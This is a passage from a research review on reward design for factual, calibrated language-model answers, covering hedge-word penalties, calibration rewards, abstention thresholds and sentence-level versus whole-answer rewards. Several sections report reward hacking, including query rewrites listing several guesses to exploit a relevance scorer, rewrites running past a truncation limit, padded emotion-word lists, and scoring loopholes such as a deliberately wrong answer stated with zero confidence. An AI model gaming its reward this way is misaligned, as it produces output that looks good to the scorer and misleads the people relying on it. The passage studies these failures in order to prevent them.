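*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports an attempt to stop hedging while training a 32-billion-parameter model to write detailed descriptions of images. A judging model compares each description with a reference description, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. The method then combines the errors it finds into a single reward for the whole description.

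The researchers expected the model to avoid errors by writing "possibly", "might be" or "A or B", and they took two measures against this. First, they instructed the judge to count a hedged description of a color or object as an error if the image shows it clearly. Vague descriptions also count as errors, such as "several Chinese characters" when the text is readable. Hedging is acceptable if the image is ambiguous.

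The judge also grades each error, and the weights show how these instructions affect the threshold. A false statement normally has a weight of 1.6 and an omission 1.25. With b = 0, c = 1.6 and h = −1.25, the model should include a detail if it has more than about a 22% chance of being right, assuming the judge would notice its omission. If the judge treats a hedge as a false statement, h is −1.6 and the threshold drops to zero, so any guess scores at least as well as a hedge.

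The second measure is a discount on the finished reward R:

R × exp(−0.1 × max(0, n_amb − n_free))

Here n_amb is the number of hedging phrases in the description, and n_free is the number allowed without penalty, one for every 90 words. A program counts the phrases using a fixed list that includes "probably", "seems", "roughly" and "hard to tell", as well as alternatives between objects, colors or numbers.

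| Hedges above the quota | Reward is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.607 |

A description of 270 words can have three hedges for free. With eight, a reward of 0.80 would drop to 0.49.

The researchers trained the model with and without the discount and counted hedges in its descriptions of 160 test images. The model used 1.75 hedges per 100 words without the discount and 0.89 with it. The judge's instructions against hedging applied in both runs, so the instructions alone left about twice as many hedges as the instructions and the discount together. The lower rate is close to the free quota of at most 1.1 hedges per 100 words, so the model may have learned to use up its quota.

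The experiment shows that a discount on hedge words reduces their use, but not that claim-by-claim checking had increased it, because the paper gives no hedge rate for the model before reinforcement learning or for the versions trained on whole-answer scores. The count also uses the same word list as the discount, so a model that switched to phrases outside the list would appear to have improved. The paper warns that models may learn to hedge in ways the list doesn't catch.

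Another safeguard gives a description a neutral reward instead of the maximum when the judge finds no differences from the reference. Without it, a short or noncommittal description might earn the maximum because it contains nothing for the judge to dispute.

### Covering several answers at once

A model can hedge without words like "possibly" by covering several guesses at once. For example, in *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite people's searches on a commercial short-video search engine, using the search and the last video the person had watched. A rewrite scored well if the site's relevance model matched it more closely with videos people had clicked on than with videos they had ignored.

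During a pilot, the rewrites slowly grew longer while the reward kept improving. The model had learned to add clauses naming several things the person might want. For example, it might rewrite the search "jaguar" as "jaguar car review, jaguar animal hunting". The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to texts that shared more words with a video. Clicked videos usually covered more interests than ignored ones, so the extra words raised the clicked videos' scores more.

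A second flaw was that the system cut off rewrites at 30 tokens and scored only the remaining text, so running over the limit had no direct effect on the reward.

Wen and colleagues added a small penalty for both problems. The reward is multiplied by

min(25 ÷ L, 1)^0.05

where L is the length in tokens, and by another 0.98 if the rewrite hits the limit. For a 30-token rewrite that was cut off, the two factors together take away only about 3%. Yet when they trained on the same week of data with and without the penalty, the average length fell from 27.6 tokens to 22.9, and the share of rewrites that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%. The main reward rose slightly, from 1.334 to 1.352. A penalty this small may be enough because the training compares the best and worst of 30 rewrites, so minor differences in reward can change which ones it picks.

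They didn't report how many rewrites named several interests, with or without the penalty. The shorter rewrites suggest that the model did this less under the penalty, but it could also have saved tokens in other ways. The reward applied to the whole rewrite, so the case isn't evidence about sentence-level feedback. It does show a trained model covering several possible answers because the scorer rewarded a match more than it punished a miss.

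*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports something similar in a model that names the emotions in a video. The model produced long lists of emotion words because synonyms didn't affect the score and each extra word was another chance to match the right answer. In response, the researchers added a penalty based on how many words the model gives compared with the reference answer.

A fact checker that splits answers into claims would score such lists differently depending on their wording. "She was born in 1950 or 1951" is one claim, and it is true if either year is right. "She was born in 1950. Some sources say 1951" may become two claims, and if the second is read as saying she was born in 1951, at least one of them is false. Training a model with such a checker would therefore tend to favor the "or" wording.

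### The cost to honest uncertainty

Penalizing hedge words could also remove warranted hedges, like the "may" in "Mallory and Irvine may have reached the summit". ClaimDiff-RL's judge allows warranted hedges, but its word list doesn't. A foggy photograph might contain six things that nobody could identify with confidence, but a 270-word description of it could still use only three hedges without a penalty.

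The discount leaves occasional uncertainty alone, as intended, only within the quota. Beyond it, the discount can be harsher than the penalty for being wrong. Suppose the judge finds ten differences between a description and its reference, and the description has a reward of 0.5, meaning the two are equally good. In the main version of the reward, one more serious error lowers the reward by 0.05. One more hedge above the quota lowers it by 0.048, even if the judge considers the hedge reasonable, so the model would do better to state a guess with only a 5% chance of being right than to hedge. With five differences, an error lowers the reward by 0.1, and a guess needs about a 52% chance of being right to be the better choice.

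A fixed list of hedge words also catches words that aren't used as hedges. The list includes "around" and "appears", so it would count "a scarf around her neck" and "a dog appears in the foreground" unless the full search pattern excludes them. It would also miss vague phrases such as "a dark vehicle", which a model might write when it can't determine whether a car is blue or black.

The measured damage was small, though. With the discount, false statements fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per description, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set of 3,000 images, the trained model's excess of errors over the reference descriptions grew from 0.52 to 0.68. These are single runs, and they give no sign that the model began to guess wildly. It's unknown whether the model kept the right hedges, because nobody checked whether the remaining ones were on details that were hard to see.

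Image description also suits this kind of penalty because the judge can see the picture and tell whether a definite answer was available. When someone asks a chatbot about a little-known person, the model may have to answer from memory, and it may only partly recall a fact that is clear on Wikipedia. The rule "hedge only if the evidence is ambiguous" would then push the model to guess. To protect that kind of doubt, a reward has to account for how often the model is right when it says "probably", which a count of hedge words can't do.

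## Rewards that make hedging pay only when the model is unsure

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims it states with 70% confidence should be true. Several research groups have built rewards that encourage calibration by comparing the model's stated confidence in each claim with whether the claim is true.

### The Brier score

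Most of these rewards build on the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The table shows a claim with a 0.7 chance of being true.

| Stated confidence | Score if true | Score if false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
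| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's stated confidence affects only the second part, which is zero when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest confidence gives the best average score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper, such as scoring by the plain difference between confidence and outcome. The average here would then be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the model would do best by claiming certainty.

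The Brier score also penalizes needless hedges. If a model is 99% sure of a fact but states it with 70% confidence, its average penalty is 0.094 instead of 0.010. A reward that only subtracts points for false statements does not penalize the same hedge.

### Adding confidence to a correctness reward

Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by combining the score with a reward for being correct. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

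reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. With honest confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating its true confidence in it.

The logarithmic score is also a proper rule, but it cannot replace the Brier score in this formula because it has no lower limit. It is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If it were added to the correctness reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

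Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the needed ones, so the model often lacked the information to be sure of its answer.

In the next table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. "Ranking" is the probability that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

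| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | – |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 92 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 249 |
| RLCR, tested without an analysis of uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.09 | – | 113 |

After training on correctness alone, the model had a calibration error of 37%, equal to its share of wrong answers. A model would get the same result by claiming near certainty every time. RLCR made the model express doubt more often, and the improved ranking shows that its confidence also better separated right answers from wrong ones. Most of the extra length came from a passage where the model analyzed its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number.

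The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.40 before training. All these questions have short answers, so the results can't show whether RLCR would add filler to an essay.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models encourage guessing rather than hedging. They give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a major reason models still state falsehoods confidently. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts.

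In terms of the threshold from the previous section, this kind of grading makes a plain claim worthwhile at any chance above 0%, whereas penalties alone require 100%. Kalai and colleagues propose letting the test set the threshold openly. Each question would come with a confidence target t and a statement of the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. By the same threshold formula, answering then pays only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.)

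They want to add these instructions to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence by comparison. Stating the target also makes comparisons fairer. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may score best under one penalty and a bold model under another, but a model that can adjust to a stated target could score best under all of them.

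The proposal fits single factual questions best. For a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, though they say considering the number of errors would be natural. Used as a training reward, the one-falsehood rule would resemble the all-or-nothing rewards that led some models to write shorter answers. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" don't account for hedging or omitted details.

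### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Some benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS, now take abstention into account, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). The paper recommends scoring models at every threshold and reporting how often they abstain, since a model with 85% accuracy and 5% abstention behaves differently from one with the same accuracy and 40% abstention.

The evidence that models adjust to a stated threshold is mixed. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used an equivalent rule that gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) reports that the four frontier models in their case study abstained more as t rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would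 have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Moon tested the rule on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt's wording affected abstention much more than t did. With t at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

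The models' poor knowledge of their own limits can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they scored 0.037.

Training on the penalty doesn't necessarily help. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, stating a random t in each prompt and applying the matching penalty. The model's refusal rate hardly depended on t. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, so it had learned to abstain more often but not to choose better when to abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports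 a training method that does teach models to adjust their decisions to the stated target.

Wu, Liu and colleagues had more success when the model stated a confidence q and a simple rule made the decision, abstaining whenever q was below t. To train it, they rescaled the rewards so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leaves the threshold at t. They then averaged the reward over all values of t from 0 to 1:

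- A correct answer earns q + (q − q²), or 2q − q².
- A wrong answer earns −q + (q − q²), or −q².

RLCR gives exactly these rewards, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². Training on a correctness reward plus the Brier score therefore amounts to grading each answer under every possible penalty at once.

On a hard set of mathematics problems, the researchers measured how much abstaining improved the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, averaged over thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5, a much larger model. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio more than doubled for the small model and rose by about a quarter for GPT-5.

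### Confidence in long answers

A long answer contains many claims, so a single confidence score for the whole text does little to show which parts to trust. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a model to express doubt throughout a paragraph. They based the reward on what a reader could learn from the paragraph.

In the first stage, Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs on a topic. Another language model summarized them, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learned to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, a program standing in for the reader used only Llama's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

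The trained model was much better calibrated than one trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. Its stated confidence also covered a wide range. This matters because a model could be perfectly calibrated by stating its average accuracy for every claim, but readers would then have no way to tell which claims to doubt.

Band and colleagues noticed, however, that their calibrated models made a higher proportion of less precise claims. They print two short biographies of Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer. The accuracy-trained model's biography has 126 words and six dates, and some of its information is false. The calibrated model's biography has 129 words and no dates, and six of its seven sentences contain a statement of confidence. The calibration results suggest that hedges were generally well placed, but this example has many of them.

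In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence instead of hedging in the prose. A checking model rated each sentence's accuracy, and the reward was an average of logarithmic scores over all the sentences, plus minor rewards for qualities such as informativeness. With GRPO, the total reward applies to the whole answer.

In an answer about stiff person syndrome, a rare autoimmune disorder, one trained model gave a confidence score of 2 to its false statement that doctors usually treat the condition with antibiotics, and a 7 to a correct sentence about antibody tests. The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about people, places and other subjects. The correlation measures how well confidence ranks sentences by accuracy, where 100 is perfect.

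| Training | Calibration error | Correlation | Words per answer | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 15.1 | 58.8 | 132 | 0.73 |
| GRPO | 8.2 | 63.1 | 131 | 0.73 |
| DPO | 5.4 | 62.1 | 134 | 0.74 |

The untrained model's answers averaged 134 words with an accuracy of 0.72, so training barely changed length or accuracy. The confidence scores tracked accuracy more closely after training, and the gain in correlation was larger on biographies, from 58.9 to 68.7 with GRPO. When the untrained model rated sentences in a fixed text, its calibration error was only 6.0, so its confidence was roughly right on average, but its correlation was 9.1, which made the scores almost useless for finding errors.

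Wu, Liu and colleagues also extended their method to individual claims in a mathematical solution. Replacing a doubtful step with "I don't know" would make the solution hard to follow, so they kept the full text and highlighted the uncertain claims. They had no labels for individual steps, so they trained the confidence estimates using only whether the final answer was right. Flagging claims produced a gain of 0.183 on their logarithmic scale, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.183 gain is much smaller than their method's gain for whole answers.

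### Words instead of numbers

Percentages are easy to score but awkward to read. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot saying it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. Most people would prefer "probably" or "I think", but a scoring rule needs a number for each phrase. To evaluate the biographies in their experiments, Band and colleagues gave a language model a short list of phrases with typical probabilities from a human study and let it estimate the probabilities of other phrases.

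A model can be calibrated according to such a list and still mislead its readers. Suppose the list puts "likely" at 70%, and 70% of the claims the model calls likely are true. A reader who takes the word to mean 90% will be overconfident. The reader's average Brier score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same as if the model had said 50% and the reader had believed it. Another reader may take "likely" to mean 60%, so no choice of wording suits both.

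Band and colleagues also tested their model with human readers, and the results closely matched those with simulated readers. But they note that many of the model's statements were fairly unambiguous, such as percentages, and that future work should examine how people interpret vaguer wording.

### Why calibration does not remove filler

A calibration reward does not penalize trivially true sentences. A model that writes "Formula One is a motor sport" with 100% confidence gets a perfect Brier score, while a specific claim it is unsure of gets a worse score on average, even when the model is honest about its doubt.

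| Chance of being true, honestly stated | Average Brier score | Average reward with correctness added |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging either score over an answer's sentences, or adding up the rewards in the last column, would therefore reward padding. Vaguer claims, such as a decade in place of an exact date, would usually score better too. RLCR avoids this on short questions because a program compares the answer with a known correct answer, so a truism about motor sport counts as wrong when the question asks where Byrne was born.

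The reward in *LoVeC* has the same weakness. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues print, a sentence that is certain to be true scores 33.1 points at a confidence of 10. A sentence with a 70% chance of being wholly true, and otherwise wholly false, averages 28.6 points at a confidence of 7. Only the minor reward for informativeness would discourage a model from replacing the second sentence with the first.

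Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of reward hacking and found none. They compared the answers' length, accuracy, and variety of vocabulary and meaning, and checked 100 samples per method for repetition, copying and stock templates. These checks could miss irrelevant sentences that replaced useful ones of similar length. Training also made only one pass through the data and changed less than 1% of the model's parameters, so the model may not have trained enough to exploit the weakness.

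The reader-based reward of Band and colleagues addresses part of the problem. A truism doesn't help the reader answer a trivia question, so it doesn't raise the reward, but it lowers the reward only if it takes the place of something useful. In their calibrated biography of Byrne, the model writes that the details of his career are unclear and then that it is "certain" of his profound impact on Formula One cars. To discourage such sentences, a developer would still need to reward relevance separately, as in the fact-checking experiments.

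## Sentence-level feedback compared with whole-answer feedback

Several research groups have trained the same model on the same task with local scores and, separately, with a single score per answer. Most wanted to know which version wrote better answers, so they often report length but almost never count hedges.

### Toxic text

In 2023 Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an early language model, to continue prompts from the web without becoming toxic. An automatic detector called Perspective rates a text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). In one version of the training, the model received a single reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the other, each sentence earned

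toxicity of the text before the sentence − toxicity of the text including it

The reported toxicity is the highest toxicity score among four samples per prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower numbers suggest more fluent writing.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One score per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
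| One score per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence scores form a telescoping sum, so adding harmless sentences doesn't raise the total. If three sentences take the toxicity from 0 to 0.1, then 0.4, then 0.3, they score −0.1, −0.3 and +0.1, for a total of −0.3. A single score for the whole text would be 0.7. The single score is always 1 higher than the total of the sentence scores, so both methods rank finished texts identically.

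This makes it an unusually clean test of density, and the local scores did better on both measures. But the texts had at most 48 tokens, which is two or three sentences, so there was little room for padding. Hedging also had little benefit, because the detector doesn't check facts.

### Three scores for one answer

Wu and colleagues' second experiment was closer to ordinary chatbot use. They trained T5-large, another early model, to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. Three reward models scored each answer:

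- The relevance model gave +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, depending on whether it found irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text.
- The factuality model gave +1 or −1 to each sentence.
- The completeness model gave one score to the whole answer.

For comparison, the same model was also trained with a single reward model based on people's overall preferences. When human raters compared answers to 200 questions, the answers trained on three scores had fewer factual errors, and were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Raters preferred them overall in 30.5% of cases and preferred the answers trained on overall preferences in 24.5%. In this experiment, the whole-answer feedback also led to more filler, as the model wrote more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than it had before reinforcement learning.

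The scorers differed in accuracy, however. The preference model picked the answer that people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The completeness model was 70.9% accurate on its narrower question. A single score from a more accurate model might have worked as well as the three scores.

Wu and colleagues also removed each reward in turn. The percentages below are the shares of text that the relevance and factuality models accepted.

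| Rewards used | Relevant | Factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages and its answers grew by 76%. Based on the earlier arithmetic, we would expect this padding when every accepted sentence adds a point, though the completeness reward probably encouraged it too. The relevance reward, a second local score that penalized irrelevant text, was enough to prevent it.

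Without the factuality reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and made up more facts. Without the completeness reward, its answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information. These answers were only 8% shorter than those with all three rewards, so it would have been hard to tell from length alone what was missing.

Small changes in the weights also mattered. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average length on the test questions from 99 to 75 and the completeness score from 0.14 to −0.23. This may be partly because the relevance model was bad at judging background information. All 20 of the mistakes that Wu and colleagues examined involved background that was useful or closely related to the question. A penalty on filler from such a model also discourages helpful context.

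### Image descriptions

*ClaimDiff-RL*, discussed earlier for its penalty on hedge words, gives the most direct evidence on omission. Its main experiment compares judging descriptions claim by claim with scoring whole descriptions from 0 to 10, using the same judging model, training images and starting model. One version of the whole-description judge receives a reference description, and the other receives only the image.

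Let D be the number of differences that the claim-by-claim judge finds between the model's description and the reference, and let E_model and E_ref be the weighted error totals of the two descriptions. The researchers tried two rewards, in which 1.6 is the weight of a false statement:

- relative reward = ½ − ½ × (E_model − E_ref) ÷ (1.6 × D)
- actor-only reward = 1 − E_model ÷ (1.6 × D)

The "actor" is the model in training. If D is 0, both rewards take the neutral value mentioned earlier.

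Suppose there are ten differences, across which the model makes three false statements and the reference has five omissions, each weighted 1.25. The relative reward is 0.55 and the actor-only reward is 0.70. If the model adds a detail that the reference lacks, the relative reward rises by about 0.03 if the detail is true and falls by 0.05 if it is false, so adding it is worthwhile if it is more than about 61% likely to be true. Under the actor-only reward the threshold is 70%, which makes the model more cautious.

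Training on whole-description scores quickly reduced false statements, but the descriptions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference. With claim-by-claim judging, descriptions stayed longer. The relative reward kept omissions low, and the actor-only reward steadily reduced false statements without adding many omissions. These results suggest that scoring claims separately is not what teaches models to say less.

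The next table shows scores on a public benchmark that tests whether descriptions are correct and thorough. Counting objects is one of its nine categories.

| Training | Average score | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Whole-description score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Whole-description score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Claim by claim, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 |
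| Claim by claim, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |

The whole-description judge's instructions may explain much of this. They called for a larger penalty for false statements than for omissions but didn't specify how much larger, whereas the claim-by-claim reward fixed the ratio at 1.6 to 1.25. Judges also overlook omissions, and those they overlook do little to lower the score. Given a human-written reference, a judge found 0.80 missing facts per image in one trained model's descriptions. Without the reference, it found only 0.44 in the same descriptions.

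Claim-by-claim judging can also produce omissions if the penalties are heavy enough. When every kind of error had the same weight, descriptions trained with the relative reward averaged 2.18 false statements and 0.49 missing facts. With the standard weights, the averages were 1.60 and 0.76, and raising the weights to 2 for a false statement and 1.5 for an omission changed them to 1.32 and 0.92. The weights therefore moved the model along the same trade-off between false statements and omissions.

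*ClaimDiff-RL* gives each description one combined reward, so its experiment tests how finely the judge evaluates a description, not the effect of rewarding each sentence separately. It also doesn't show which kind of judging led to more hedging, because the hedge rates are missing, as mentioned earlier.

### Local scores learned from ordinary preferences

The sentence scores described so far came from looking for faults, but sentence scores can also be learned from the usual training data, in which people choose between two complete answers. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) score each sentence by how much it changes the reward model's rating of the answer so far. The whole answer's score is a weighted sum of these changes, and the reward model learns both the ratings and the weights from people's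 choices. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer, this model beat an ordinary one by 2.7 percentage points.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses segments shorter than sentences, usually phrases. A new segment begins wherever the language model is unsure which token comes next. The paper also tests a sentence-level version, but that version treats commas and colons as sentence endings.

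The table shows AlpacaEval results. The win rates for the two Llama models are against their own starting versions, and those for Phi-3-mini are against the benchmark's standard baseline, so win rates are comparable only within each model. The adjusted win rate corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Model | Reward model | Win rate | Adjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
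| Llama 3.2 3B | Whole answer | 71.6% | 56.0% | 467 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sentence | 78.4% | 60.3% | 558 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole answer | 69.3% | 59.7% | 1,587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentence | 75.7% | 71.5% | 1,447 |
| Phi-3-mini | Whole answer | 29.1% | 27.1% | 2,164 |
| Phi-3-mini | Sentence | 32.9% | 25.6% | 2,626 |
| Phi-3-mini | Segment | 34.5% | 31.1% | 2,257 |

Sentence-level rewards made answers about 20% longer for two of the models and 9% shorter for the third. The strongest evidence of padding here comes from Phi-3-mini trained on sentence scores. Its answers were the longest, and its adjusted win rate was lower than with whole-answer scores.

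Part of the lengthening may depend on where the scores' zero point is set. Yin and colleagues normalize each segment's score by subtracting the average score for segments at that position in an answer, then rescaling the result. When they skipped this step, answers grew from 2,257 to 2,446 characters and the adjusted win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%. This fits the earlier point that adding a constant to every sentence's score changes how much reward a longer answer gets.

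Both papers also report using an ordinary whole-answer reward model to score parts of an answer, which made answers shorter. Phi-3-mini's average length dropped from 2,164 characters to 691, and its win rate from 29.1% to 6.5%. Llama 3.2 3B's average length fell from 467 to 219, but the 8B model's fell only 9%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a model trained to rate complete answers scores single sentences inaccurately. These results are the clearest sign in these comparisons that dense feedback can lead models to say less, but they came from a scorer unsuited to rating parts of an answer.

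### The same scores, delivered once or piece by piece

The best evidence on density comes from experiments that keep the same scorer and change only when the model receives its scores. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, in which Llama 2 7B was trained to answer questions with citations. The model gained 0.2 points for each key fact it included, each sentence its citations supported, and each citation that was needed. It lost 0.2 points for each missing key fact, unsupported sentence, or unnecessary citation. One version assigned the total to the last token of the answer, while the other assigned the sentence and citation scores to the sentences and citations they applied to.

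On 2,169 questions from a dataset the model had not trained on, answers averaged 3.4 sentences before reinforcement learning, 3.8 after reinforcement learning with a single total score, and 3.4 after it with local scores. Local scores raised the share of sentences with supporting citations from 53.6% to 56.2%. Factual precision was the same, at about 84%.

Qiu et al. and Yin et al. made similar comparisons with their own reward models. The next table combines the length results from all three papers. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts.

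| Model and test | Single total | Local scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, questions with citations (sentences) | 3.75 | 3.38 | −10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval | 623 | 558 | −10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | 583 | 638 | +9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 1,550 | 1,447 | −7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 2,063 | 2,021 | −2% |
| Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval (characters) | 2,079 | 2,257 | +9% |
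| Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard (tokens) | 620 | 593 | −4% |

Local scores made answers shorter in five cases and longer in two, never by more than about 10%. With the same scorer, delivering scores locally doesn't seem to lengthen answers in general. The Phi-3-mini rows are less well controlled than the others, because the single reward was an average over segments while the local rewards added up. Length is also only a rough guide to filler, since general remarks can replace specific facts without making an answer longer.

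In the most recent comparison, *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write long reports with three kinds of reward: one score for the whole report, the total of its paragraph scores given at the end, or a separate reward for each paragraph. On a benchmark of research reports scored out of 100, the three versions got 33.4, 34.2 and 35.6 overall. They got 31.9, 31.2 and 34.0 for completeness, so separate paragraph rewards did not make the reports less complete. Human readers also ranked reports from the model trained with separate paragraph rewards above those from the model trained with a single score.

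The model had little opportunity to collect rewards by adding paragraphs, because it wrote to a list of section titles and each paragraph was compared only with alternatives for the same place. The judge scored how well a paragraph fitted the outline, the preceding text and the question. It did not check facts, so hedging would not have avoided any penalty. Scores peaked at 37.0 with six segments per report and fell to 33.2 with eight, so finer segmentation was not always better.

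### An experiment that would isolate density

No comparison so far, including the FactAlign runs described earlier, holds everything but density fixed and also counts hedges and filler.

*FoRAG* (2024), a paper on answering questions from web pages, treats the level at which a checker evaluates an answer and the level at which a reward model scores it as separate choices. An experiment could vary the judging and the delivery of rewards independently by training four copies of a model:

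| | One reward at the end | A reward after each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives one overall score | Copy A | Copy B |
| Judge scores each sentence | Copy C | Copy D |

Comparing C with D would show the effect of delivering rewards locally, and comparing A with C would show the effect of judging locally. For copy B, the developer would have to divide the overall score among the sentences without changing the total. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) does something like this by dividing up a fixed reward budget. Xu and colleagues have in effect trained A, C and a version of D for reports.

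All four copies would need the same starting model, questions, drift penalty and judge. The judge should check for the same faults each time and always read the complete answer. If it read only part of the answer, copy D might repeat its caveats just because the first one was missing from the text being judged.

Whether C and D differ also depends on the training algorithm. Basic GRPO uses only an answer's total reward, so C and D would be identical. PPO can credit each token with the rewards that come after it. If the totals are equal and there is no discounting, C and D still have the same best answer under PPO, so any difference between them would come from how training proceeds.

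A fifth copy could be trained with each sentence credited only with its own score, which does change the incentives. For example, an answer might open with "There are three reasons for this." Under PPO, that sentence shares the penalty if the three reasons turn out to be false. If it gets only its own score, false reasons later in the answer don't lower its reward.

Researchers should compare the copies after they have moved equally far from the starting model, as well as after equal numbers of updates. Local rewards often speed up learning, so after the same number of updates, copy D may hedge more only because it has learned more of the rewarded behaviour.

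The researchers could tell needless hedges from warranted ones by asking the untrained model each question 20 times. A hedge is probably needless on a fact the model gets right 19 times, but reasonable on one it gets right 10 times. They could count filler as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* does, with people checking the relevance labels. They could measure omissions with checklists of key points like those Wang and colleagues wrote for *From Refuse to Richness*.

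Researchers should run the whole experiment at least twice, once with penalties only and once with a point for every sentence that passes. If giving feedback sentence by sentence itself encourages hedging and filler, copy D should hedge or pad more than copy C under both rules. If the scoring rule is responsible, C and D should behave much alike, and both should change when the rule changes.

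## Other causes of long, vague and padded answers

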